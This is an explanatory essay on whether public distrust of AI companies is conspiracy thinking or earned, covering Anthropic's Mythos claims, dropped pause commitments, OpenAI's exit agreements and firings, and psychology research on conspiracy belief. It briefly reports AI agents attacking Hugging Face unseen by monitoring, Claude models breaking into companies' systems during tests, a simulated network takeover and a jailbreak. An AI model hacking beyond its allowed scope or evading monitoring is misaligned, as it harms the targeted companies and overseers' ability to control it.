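In an article titled *'Safety first' puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, which the AI Now Institute excerpts, Khlaaf noted that Anthropic had given no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing automated security tools. If most of the flaws a tool reports are false positives, meaning they don't exist, the tool mostly wastes the time of the people who have to check them. Khlaaf added that the company's "safety first" image let it present the lack of any release, even a limited one for independent evaluation, as a public service.

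Anthropic later published some of these numbers, for flaws that Mythos had found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read.

| Flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported by Mythos | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical severity by Mythos | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical severity | 1,094 |

Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* reports that six independent security firms did most of the checking and that 90.6% of the flaws they examined were real. Davi Ottenheimer, who writes a security blog, points out that this rate describes only the 1,752 of 23,019 flaws that people checked. The share of real flaws among the rest could be higher or lower, depending on how the firms chose their sample. A low rate of false alarms also doesn't answer Khlaaf's other question, because an older and cheaper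 tool might have found many of the same flaws.

Only 75 of the flaws had patches at that point, by Ottenheimer's count. The security expert Bruce Schneier found this suspicious in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026). He called Glasswing a fantastic PR move, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and said Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem.

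Software maintainers can take months to fix a real flaw, so a low patch count is weak evidence that Anthropic exaggerated. Schneier's complaint about the withheld details is stronger, because in April outsiders had to take the company's word for almost everything. The journalist Om Malik thought the name Mythos was fitting, since a mythos is a story that people receive without verifying (*The Myth, the Mythos and the Man*, On my Om, 2026).

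Outsiders later confirmed part of the warning. The newsletter of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute watched Mythos complete a simulated 32-step takeover of a corporate network without help. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a US official said in June that the model had found such flaws during an authorised test. Both results are hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic invented the danger, though neither shows that Mythos was as far ahead of other tools as the publicity implied.

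The warning also did not protect Anthropic's sales. In June the company released Mythos 5 to vetted customers and Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, to everyone else. Within days the Trump administration put export controls on both, and Anthropic shut off access. Anthropic was in a weak position to object because it had described its own product as a potential weapon. Masnick and Gellis, who write for the blog Techdirt, report that a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, prompted the controls, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had alerted the government.

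### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

The conspiratorial version of this view blames the donors who fund the companies' critics rather than the companies. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that Americans' distrust of AI was manufactured. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time.

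Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that want advanced AI strictly regulated or halted. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a few donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was later imprisoned for fraud. She puts their combined spending on existential risk from AI at more than $1 billion and names Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy as by far the largest donor. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports nonpartisan work on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognise.

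The money does come from a few donors, and this matters. A group that depends on one donor may avoid conclusions the donor would dislike, and hundreds of organisations with the same few funders are not hundreds of independent voices. But Sacks claimed that the money had changed what Americans think, citing a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in so many ways that the gap is almost no evidence of what the donations did. Matthew Adelstein, a student who blogs about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If the donors paid for a campaign about extinction, it does not seem to have determined what most of the public worries about.

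If funding were enough to discredit an opinion, it would discredit both sides, because the industry has spent heavily too. Birhane and colleagues note that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have given political groups tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies.

### The backlash of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic in a series of posts accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The posts had 173 million views by late September. Four days after the announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for slower development of the most advanced AI. In July, OpenAI's models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared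 that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. Altman and Elon Musk backed his call to slow down.

Trump responded on 14 September by posting that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a HOAX" and that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" that pleased only China, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he called himself the "Hoax Buster" and likened the fears to warnings about climate change.

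His account was inconsistent. He said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which suggests there was something to stop, and in April he had endorsed a kill switch for AI systems. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant this as a criticism of their business sense, but it also gives reason to doubt that they were acting out of greed.

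In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published by the newsletter Model Republic, Tyler Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was spreading the counter-accusation that AI safety is a paid influence campaign. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the accusation. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising the evaluator METR. Posts in all nine categories spiked just after Coxon resigned.

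Johnston concluded that much of the activity came from an overlapping network of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups, including Leading the Future and Andreessen Horowitz. He thought the accusers could be charged with running a concerted campaign as fairly as the people they accused. He acknowledged that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI, and that some of the most frequent posters against them had no known industry ties.

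The analysis shows that people with a financial interest in avoiding regulation joined in loudly, but not that anyone coordinated them. Unconnected critics would post in the same week about a resignation that millions of people read about, and people who share an employer or a party often repeat each other's arguments without instructions. Johnston picked the accounts because they were pushing the accusation, so his sample can't show what share of the backlash they produced. He also looked at only one side, and similar searches might have found shared funders among Coxon's supporters. Johnston takes a side in this debate himself, as the founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies and campaigns for them to keep their safety promises.

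### Scott Alexander's reply

A month later, the blogger Scott Alexander gave the fullest answer to the claim of a corporate plot. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) addresses all the usual alleged motives, from raising share prices to shutting out competitors, and calls the stories "clearly false". Alexander is not neutral either, since he helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario about AI escaping human control, with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the former OpenAI employees he cites as a witness.

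Many AI researchers who don't work for the companies also see a serious risk. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, both began warning the public in 2023. LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he is not worried. Some people have also risked money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left the company in 2024, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

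This is good evidence that the worry did not begin as company publicity, though it is not perfectly independent, because Hinton worked at Google until 2023 and AI companies fund a lot of academic research. Academics may also like to think that their field is very important. But the companies would have needed to influence a very large number of people, including several who left in order to criticise them. The theory then has the problem Keeley described, that the supposed plot has to keep growing.

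Alexander next points out that Amodei was discussing the risk of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology. A 62-page record of the conversation survives. In a 2017 podcast, as an OpenAI employee, he worried about an arms race between developers and hoped to make them cooperate. The same year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept returning to how to raise more money.

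So Amodei did not invent his fear to sell Claude, and his 2026 proposal resembles one he had supported nine years earlier. There is less evidence about how his company uses the fear now. He could be sincere and still let the marketing department decide when the company issues its warnings. Brockman's reaction, if Hedley remembers it correctly, is also a reminder that one executive's sincerity doesn't show that the whole industry is sincere.

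Alexander also argues that the supposed plots would be incredibly dumb. Events in 2026 lend this some support. Anthropic temporarily lost access to its own market in June, and AI-related shares fell around the world on the Monday after Amodei's essay, as The News International's *Trump says AI fears are a 'sick conspiracy'* (2026) reports. Still, this seems the weakest of his arguments, since companies sometimes adopt foolish plans, and a plan that failed may have looked clever beforehand.

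### When sincere people propose unfair rules

Alexander's evidence is enough to reject the claim that AI leaders are frightening the public about a danger they know isn't real. It does little to weaken the capture argument, which doesn't depend on anyone lying. Economists call this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after laws that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more illegal liquor. The Baptists' sincerity did not show whether the bans were good policy.

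In an AI company, the same person can be both Baptist and bootlegger, sincerely supporting a safety rule and also profiting from it. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the US government. An executive who thinks the world is safer with their careful company in the lead will see a rule that keeps it there as a safety measure. Such a person may be harder to restrain than a cynic, because a cynic knows when they are being selfish.

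If the leading developers all promised to train no model beyond a certain capability for a year, the world might gain time to prepare. The promise could also protect them from each other, and if governments made it binding on everyone, a newcomer with a better method could not overtake them. Whether it protected them would depend on details such as who set the limit, whether it applied to the companies that proposed it, and whether small developers could afford to prove compliance. Trump predicted that strong regulation would bankrupt the AI companies, whereas under the capture argument it would protect them. People can test either prediction against the text of a particular rule without knowing what Amodei believes.

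## The view that AI developers have earned distrust

Some people accept that AI executives are sincere about the danger but doubt their companies' claims about it because of how those companies have behaved. On this view, the companies' poor poll ratings are roughly fair, and trust should follow once they do the work of becoming trustworthy.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill made the general argument in her BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust* (2002), and in later talks. She thinks people should aim to trust those who deserve it, and only those, rather than to trust more, because trusting dishonest or incompetent people does harm. Investors who lost their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff would have been better off trusting him less. Institutions can help by being competent, honest and reliable, and by giving people evidence of this that they can judge for themselves.

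A paper on trust in organisations by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) divides trustworthiness into three parts. Ability is skill in a particular area. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts you, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is sticking to principles that this person accepts, including keeping your word. An AI company could have any of these without the others. For example, it might be very good at building models but bad at containing them, or care about the public but make promises it can't keep.

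### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred signers from mentioning that it existed.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he hadn't known about the threat, and that he was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, since chief executives sign many documents. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promise.

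This case is mainly about integrity, but it also damaged a source of evidence. If speaking out could cost former employees a fortune, they are almost as likely to stay silent about a reckless company as about a careful one. Their silence is then weak evidence that nothing is badly wrong at OpenAI, though outsiders might reasonably have relied on it before.

*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a critic's allegation that Anthropic hid clauses like OpenAI's in severance agreements and backed off only after people criticised OpenAI. An Anthropic cofounder called the agreements ambiguous, but the critic cites former employees who say the clauses were explicit.

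### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first document of its kind from an AI company. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level would require. Anthropic publicly promised not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards, which implied that it would stop if it couldn't build those safeguards in time. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

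In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And some safeguards, such as protecting a model from the best state-backed hackers, were beyond any single company. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

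Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised a public list of non-binding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models.

Whether Anthropic broke a promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) depends partly on an escape clause in a footnote to the old policy. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the clause at first covered only an extreme emergency. From the second version on, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

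This is also a failure of integrity, though a milder one than OpenAI's, because Anthropic announced and explained the change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers believe the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider every lab's safety commitments worthless.

Williams and Freund, who write for the think tank GovAI, disliked Anthropic's 2026 change at first but came to prefer it to a promise to pause that they had never expected the company to keep. Their argument is a good defence of the change, but it does little to justify having let people rely on the promise for more than two years.

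The public also lost a possible warning sign. If Anthropic had stopped work and given up revenue, people would have had strong evidence that it thought the danger was real. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while the company releases the model anyway would be less convincing, because publishing a report costs the company much less. The new policy may also change again. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, so anyone relying on a particular clause has to keep checking that it is still there.

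### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They posted a letter to the company's safety oversight groups about their firings, and OpenAI then defended its decision on X. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) gives the company's account, while ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both versions.

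OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not give details.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate its models' attack on Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

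Both accounts could be partly true. An AI company has real secrets, including security details that would help a thief, and an employee with good motives can still break a sensible rule about them. If that is what happened, the dismissals are weak evidence about OpenAI's character. If the researchers are right, the dismissals count against its benevolence, because it put business first, and its integrity, because it punished people for helping an investigation it had asked for. OpenAI could make it easier to judge between the accounts by naming the rule or letting someone outside the company read the investigation's findings.

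The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. The researchers feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement on safety. An employee who gets a question from METR next month may well wonder how much they can safely say. So Ana should put a little less weight on what OpenAI's staff tell outsiders, but she doesn't have enough evidence to conclude that the company punishes dissent.

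### Safeguards switched off inside the companies

Companies often run their newest models internally without the protections that customers' versions have. Alan Chan and Sam Manning of GovAI raised this at a briefing in Washington on 29 September. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Chan as saying that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" and that models inside the laboratories haven't necessarily gone through much safety testing. Chan thought this was potentially a factor in some recent incidents but did not name any.

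The companies accept some of the facts behind this view. OpenAI acknowledged that it had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and reported that its monitoring had missed the agents' activity. After Claude models broke into three companies' systems during tests, Anthropic said it had run those tests without the monitoring it applies to public versions.

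A tester who wants to know whether a model can hack has a good reason to disable the filters that make it refuse, because otherwise the test will measure the filters instead of the model's ability. But testing without safeguards requires stronger containment, as studying live viruses does, and these companies' containment failed, which is a failure of ability. It would also be a failure of benevolence if a company had skipped precautions to save time or money, but the acknowledgements don't establish that.

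Chan also suspected that the tests companies publish before a release may not represent how they use the model internally. If so, a safety report could be accurate about the public version and still mislead readers about the risk inside the company.

Chan said that outsiders "can't trust them completely", which is a much weaker claim than that the companies always lie. He is also not a hostile outsider, since he was the lead author of a paper, published the day before the briefing, whose coauthors included OpenAI's chief scientist and a cofounder of Anthropic.

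### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

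The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), described the signatories as a rare coalition. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) reports that they included AI safety researchers as well as accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the nonprofit's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

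The main charge is that Anthropic tells the public one thing and does another. A nonprofit also said that the company warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage. Those two messages are consistent, since a technology can be both profitable and dangerous, but they suggest that the company won't readily give the technology up.

Dario Amodei had answered most of these charges four weeks earlier, in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the exchange. Calvin had listed nine complaints, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, the dropped commitment to pause, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws. He also cited a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were best understood as a misconfiguration, a claim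 it later backed away from. Amodei called the computing deals ordinary business and said dropping the pause commitment gave the company necessary flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the bill better.

Amodei then listed nine of his own decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards. Amodei thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead. The list also included biological filters so strict that rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic, and support for California's AI safety law, SB 53. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic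 to make them.

Amodei's list is decent evidence of benevolence, because a company that cared only about sales would have released Mythos sooner. But it doesn't refute the charge about integrity, since Anthropic could have sacrificed a lot for safety and still let people believe in a promise it wasn't bound to keep.

The number of signatures is weaker evidence than it seems, because most signatories were judging the same public record. A Fields medallist in mathematics, for example, has no special knowledge of how Anthropic operates. Another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, cofounded its competitor xAI. The coalition's breadth makes it hard to dismiss as a single faction, but people can dislike Anthropic for opposite reasons. An accelerationist may resent its support for regulation, while a campaigner for a pause objects to it building advanced AI at all.

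The statement describes Anthropic's rivals as racing too, and singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as different. It also doesn't claim that any other company is safer, so a reader could agree with every word and still think Anthropic was the least dangerous of the leading developers.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the signatories, judges Anthropic by its leaders' own beliefs. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he argues that people who choose to build a technology they think could destroy humanity have a duty to do everything they can to change the circumstances that make them race. He also complains that Amodei changed the subject when an interviewer asked him in September whether AI could kill all humans, a complaint about candour that anyone can check by watching the interview.

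### Amodei's "crisis of trust"

Amodei has argued that public distrust of AI has older and broader causes than his company's conduct. In an August 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), he called it "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and wrote that ordinary people always suspect companies, governments and the tech industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over", for reasons that go back decades. He did not think that warnings from AI leaders were the main cause or that cheerful advertising would help. He wrote that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer" and that the industry's failure so far to deliver its promised benefits was "totally on us".

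Critics object that this shifts the blame. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI* argues that AI has a crisis of trust because people can't trust it. It cites police officers using AI-powered cameras to stalk former partners, and managers applauding a prediction that AI would eliminate half of all jobs. These examples implicate the industry and its customers more than Anthropic. The article acknowledges that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow mass surveillance.

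The polls partly support both sides. Trust in federal health information has also fallen sharply, which fits Amodei's view that the problem goes beyond AI. But in Gallup's survey, young adults' trust in businesses that use AI fell sharply within a year, and a decades-old cause can't easily explain such a sudden drop.

Amodei's remedy also does not address the complaints about exit agreements and dropped commitments, because those are about integrity, and curing cancer would prove only a developer's ability and perhaps its benevolence. Drug companies cure diseases, and many people distrust them anyway. A patient could be grateful for a drug that Claude helped discover and still doubt Anthropic's next safety report.

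### The tobacco comparison

Industries sometimes conspire to hide the harm they cause. In January 1954 American cigarette companies published a "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with health officials and pay for research. They then spent decades casting doubt on evidence that their own scientists found convincing. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that they had conspired to deceive the public, so anyone who held this conspiracy theory in 1960 would have been right.

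In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) argues that AI companies could use the same tactics. They do much of the research on AI safety themselves and have become more secretive about the results. Academics aren't fully independent of them either. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a handful of prestigious universities, in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. Hiscott writes the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, so the argument comes from one side of the dispute.

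As Hiscott acknowledges, the comparison fails in one obvious respect, because cigarette companies denied the danger, whereas several leaders of AI companies publicise it. Cigarette companies used doubt about the evidence to say that nobody had proved smoking was harmful, whereas Anthropic used it to say that it could no longer argue strongly that the biological risk from its models was low. The cigarette companies also agreed on a common story, while AI executives attack one another's safety claims in public.

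In one respect, AI companies are in a better position to hide something than tobacco companies were. Doctors could count lung cancers among smokers without Philip Morris's permission, but outsiders can't study an unreleased AI model unless its developer gives them access.

Lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies by forcing them to release their internal documents. Nobody has produced similar documents showing AI companies jointly hiding a known danger. This is some evidence that they aren't doing so, but not very strong evidence, because the tobacco documents took decades to come out.

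### What follows from a broken promise

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 60% chance that a company is reliable, meaning it keeps expensive promises 90% of the time, and a 40% chance that it is unreliable and keeps them only 30% of the time. She therefore gives its next expensive promise a 66% chance of being kept. If the company breaks that promise, then by Bayes' rule her belief that it is reliable should fall from 60% to 18%. The chance she gives to its keeping the next such promise should fall from 66% to 41%, which makes that promise more likely to be broken than kept.

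A company's broken promises should reduce trust mainly in its similar claims. If Anthropic promises to delay a future model at great expense, its record since February is directly relevant. That record is less relevant to a test score that outsiders can reproduce, and hardly relevant to whether AI is dangerous. A broken promise should also count less against other companies than against the one that broke it, although they face much the same pressures.

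A broken promise is also weak evidence of a coordinated plot. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 5% chance that the leading companies are secretly working together to deceive the public. He estimates that a company in such a plot would drop an expensive promise 70% of the time, and that a company just trying to keep up with its competitors would do so 60% of the time. If a company drops one, his estimate of the chance of a plot should rise only to about 6%.

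Even that may be too much in Anthropic's case. The company said it dropped its commitment because it couldn't count on rivals to stop too, which would have been less of a problem for companies that could secretly coordinate. Ben might answer that this explanation is a pretext, but then he needs evidence of the plot other than the dropped promise.

Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If that happens, imitation and competition will be enough to explain it, though several broken promises in a row could look more like coordination than one would. Showing a plot would require evidence that the companies had agreed on the changes beforehand, such as messages between their executives.

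## The view that conspiracy beliefs about AI are errors that evidence can correct

Some people believe that AI companies are plotting against the public, though a broken promise is weak evidence of a plot. Many psychologists treat conspiracy beliefs as errors with ordinary causes, and recent experiments suggest that good evidence can correct a fair number of them. If the same is true of beliefs about AI companies, explaining the facts well should remove some of the distrust, but most of Ana's should remain because hers isn't an error.

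### Why people believe in plots

In The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip* (November 2026), Benjamin Dow, who studies conspiracy beliefs at Southern Methodist University's business school, warns that the debate about AI is acquiring some of the features that distorted discussion of Covid-19. He argues that people adopt conspiracy theories partly to satisfy three needs: to make sense of uncertainty, to feel secure and in control, and to belong. He thinks AI activates all three. Nobody knows how quickly it will improve or which jobs it will replace, and even the people who build it disagree, so an explanation in which somebody planned everything is appealing.

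Dow considers it reasonable to suspect that AI companies withhold information or act in their own interest. His example of going too far is the belief that companies are building AI to destroy jobs so that citizens will depend on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. People have reason to worry about jobs even without such a plot, because companies can make money by selling software that does people's work more cheaply.

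Psychologists have often tested the link between such needs and conspiracy beliefs. *Reasons to Believe* (Biddlestone, Green and colleagues, 2024) combined 279 studies with 137,406 participants. Conspiracy belief had a correlation of .14 with motives related to knowledge and certainty, .16 with security motives, and .16 with social motives, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means that two things don't rise or fall together. Squaring these correlations shows that each kind of motive accounts for only 2% to 3% of the differences between people in conspiracy belief. The links were weaker still in experiments, which are better than surveys at showing what causes what.

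Bowes, Costello and Tasimi (2023), in *The Conspiratorial Mind*, pooled 170 studies with 158,473 participants and looked at personality as well as motives. Conspiracy belief was most strongly linked to perceiving danger and threat, to relying on intuition and having odd beliefs and experiences, and to being antagonistic and acting superior. Seeing the world as dangerous correlated at .39 with conspiracy belief, which accounts for about 15% of the differences between people. This review is only partly independent confirmation of the other one, because Bowes and colleagues set out in part to replicate that team's results.

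In PsyPost's *Why do people believe in conspiracy theories?*, Bowes was surprised that about 90% of the 52 traits and motives predicted conspiracy belief. Because there are so many predictors, and many are weak, nobody could tell from someone's personality whether they think AI companies stage their tests, let alone whether the companies do.

Conspiracy mentality is a person's general readiness to explain events by secret plots. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, measured it by asking 298 American online workers how far they agreed with five statements, one of which was that many important things happen that the public never hears about. People with a stronger conspiracy mentality had somewhat more negative attitudes towards AI, with a correlation of −.22, which accounts for about 5% of the differences in attitude.

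Conspiracy mentality therefore seems too weak to explain why 74% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The link could be stronger for distrust of the companies, since Stein and colleagues asked about the technology, not its makers. On average, their participants also leaned slightly towards agreeing with the conspiracy mentality statements (3.36 on a scale from 1 to 5), which is not surprising because governments and companies do keep many important things secret. Agreeing that they do is not a sign of irrationality.

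### What makes people suspect a plot behind AI

In *Suspicious of AI?*, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) looked for features of AI itself that lead people to suspect a plot. They ran four studies with 1,897 participants in total.

The first was a survey of 300 Americans that included ten conspiratorial statements. Five accused people, such as the claim that governments and corporations use AI to monitor individuals constantly. The other five accused AI itself, such as the claim that it intentionally collects information to control humanity. People who agreed with one kind usually agreed with the other (a correlation of .78), so the researchers combined both into a single score.

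Conspiracy belief was higher among people who thought AI could operate without human help (a correlation of .32) and lower among people who thought AI's interests matched human interests (−.19). It was not significantly correlated with how transparent (.00) or how intelligent (.09) people thought AI was.

A survey can't show that seeing AI as autonomous causes conspiracy belief, so Zhao and colleagues followed it with three experiments. Participants read about a fictional AI system, either a recommendation tool in a shopping app or a chatbot in a banking app. The researchers randomly varied whether the system needed input from its users and whether it served the users' interests or the company's. The table shows the average conspiracy belief in each group, on a scale from 1 to 7.

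| Experiment | Participants | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Serves users | Serves the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping app, US | 400 | 2.83 | 3.74 | 2.97 | 3.61 |
| Banking app, US | 400 | 2.59 | 3.13 | 2.60 | 3.10 |
| Shopping app, US and China | 797 | 2.73 | 3.43 | 2.70 | 3.45 |

Both features made a difference every time. But all of these averages were below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant still leaned towards rejecting the conspiratorial statements.

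Zhao and colleagues thought that these features make AI seem threatening to society and people then look for someone to blame. To test this, they asked participants how much they worried that AI would harm society. In the American shopping experiment, this worry helped explain the effect of autonomy but not of shared interests. In the banking experiment, the reverse was true. When the researchers pooled all their data, worry helped explain both. They measured worry but did not manipulate it, so suspecting a plot could also be what makes people worry.

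Chinese participants believed less in AI conspiracies than Americans did, apparently because they were less concerned about privacy. They also responded much more strongly than Americans to whether the app served its users.

Some of these participants may not have been mistaken. Those who read that the app put its developer first had learned of a conflict of interest, which would make Ana more suspicious too. But she would not conclude that governments or corporations were using a shopping app to control society, which was one of the statements in the experiment. The higher scores probably reflect both sensible caution and a jump to a much larger claim.

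The results on autonomy matter to AI companies and regulators because even honest, accurate warnings about AI may increase suspicion of the companies. When Dario Amodei warns that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet, he is telling people that AI can act on its own and that society is in danger. Both impressions may feed conspiracy belief.

This evidence is limited. Zhao and colleagues tested descriptions of consumer apps, not warnings about catastrophe, and their descriptions of autonomy were mostly about privacy. They also measured belief right after people had read a short text, so the effect may fade quickly. Companies would be unwise to respond by hiding how autonomous their systems are, since anyone who later found out would have good evidence of a cover-up. A company could instead work on the other feature, for example by promising in its contracts not to sell users' data.

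The survey asked whether AI's decisions are easy for ordinary people to understand, not whether companies publish their test results. The zero correlation with transparency therefore doesn't show that openness is useless, and it doesn't measure how people react when a company is open about risks.

### A scale that counts reasonable worries

In *Dark Future*, Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues (2025) developed the Artificial Intelligence Conspiracy Beliefs Scale, a questionnaire. They wrote 49 statements and kept 30 after expert review and statistical tests. These cover five themes: global control, disinformation, human labour and intelligence, the arms race, and personal relationships. They tested the questionnaire on 788 people in Turkey, who rated their agreement from 1 to 5.

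One statement that Lin and colleagues wrote, "AI systems will surpass human intelligence and eventually become capable of ruling humans", is a prediction about the technology, not an accusation of a secret plot. It may be wrong, but many AI researchers also worry that humans could lose control of AI. Another statement, that a handful of humans will be the power behind a world order controlled by AI, comes closer to a conspiracy theory, though it doesn't mention secrecy.

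The results also suggest that the scale measures worry about AI as much as belief in plots:

- The average score was about 3.7 out of 5, so most of these participants would count as leaning towards conspiracy belief.
- Scores were lowest, at about 3.4, on global control, the theme closest to a plot. They were about 4.0 on the arms race and on personal relationships.
- Scores had a correlation of .65 with anxiety about AI replacing jobs, but only .51 with belief in conspiracy theories in general.
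- People with graduate education scored higher (3.75) than people who had only finished high school (3.51). Biddlestone and colleagues describe earlier reviews in which conspiracy belief was slightly more common among people with lower cognitive ability, so one might have expected the opposite.

The participants were mostly young people who found the survey through forums and social media, so these averages may not hold for Turkey as a whole. But the problem with the statements would remain in any sample. Lin and colleagues suggest that government staff could use the scale to identify people's conspiratorial tendencies and design programmes to stop such beliefs from spreading. A government that did so might treat well-informed concern about AI weapons as a problem to fix.

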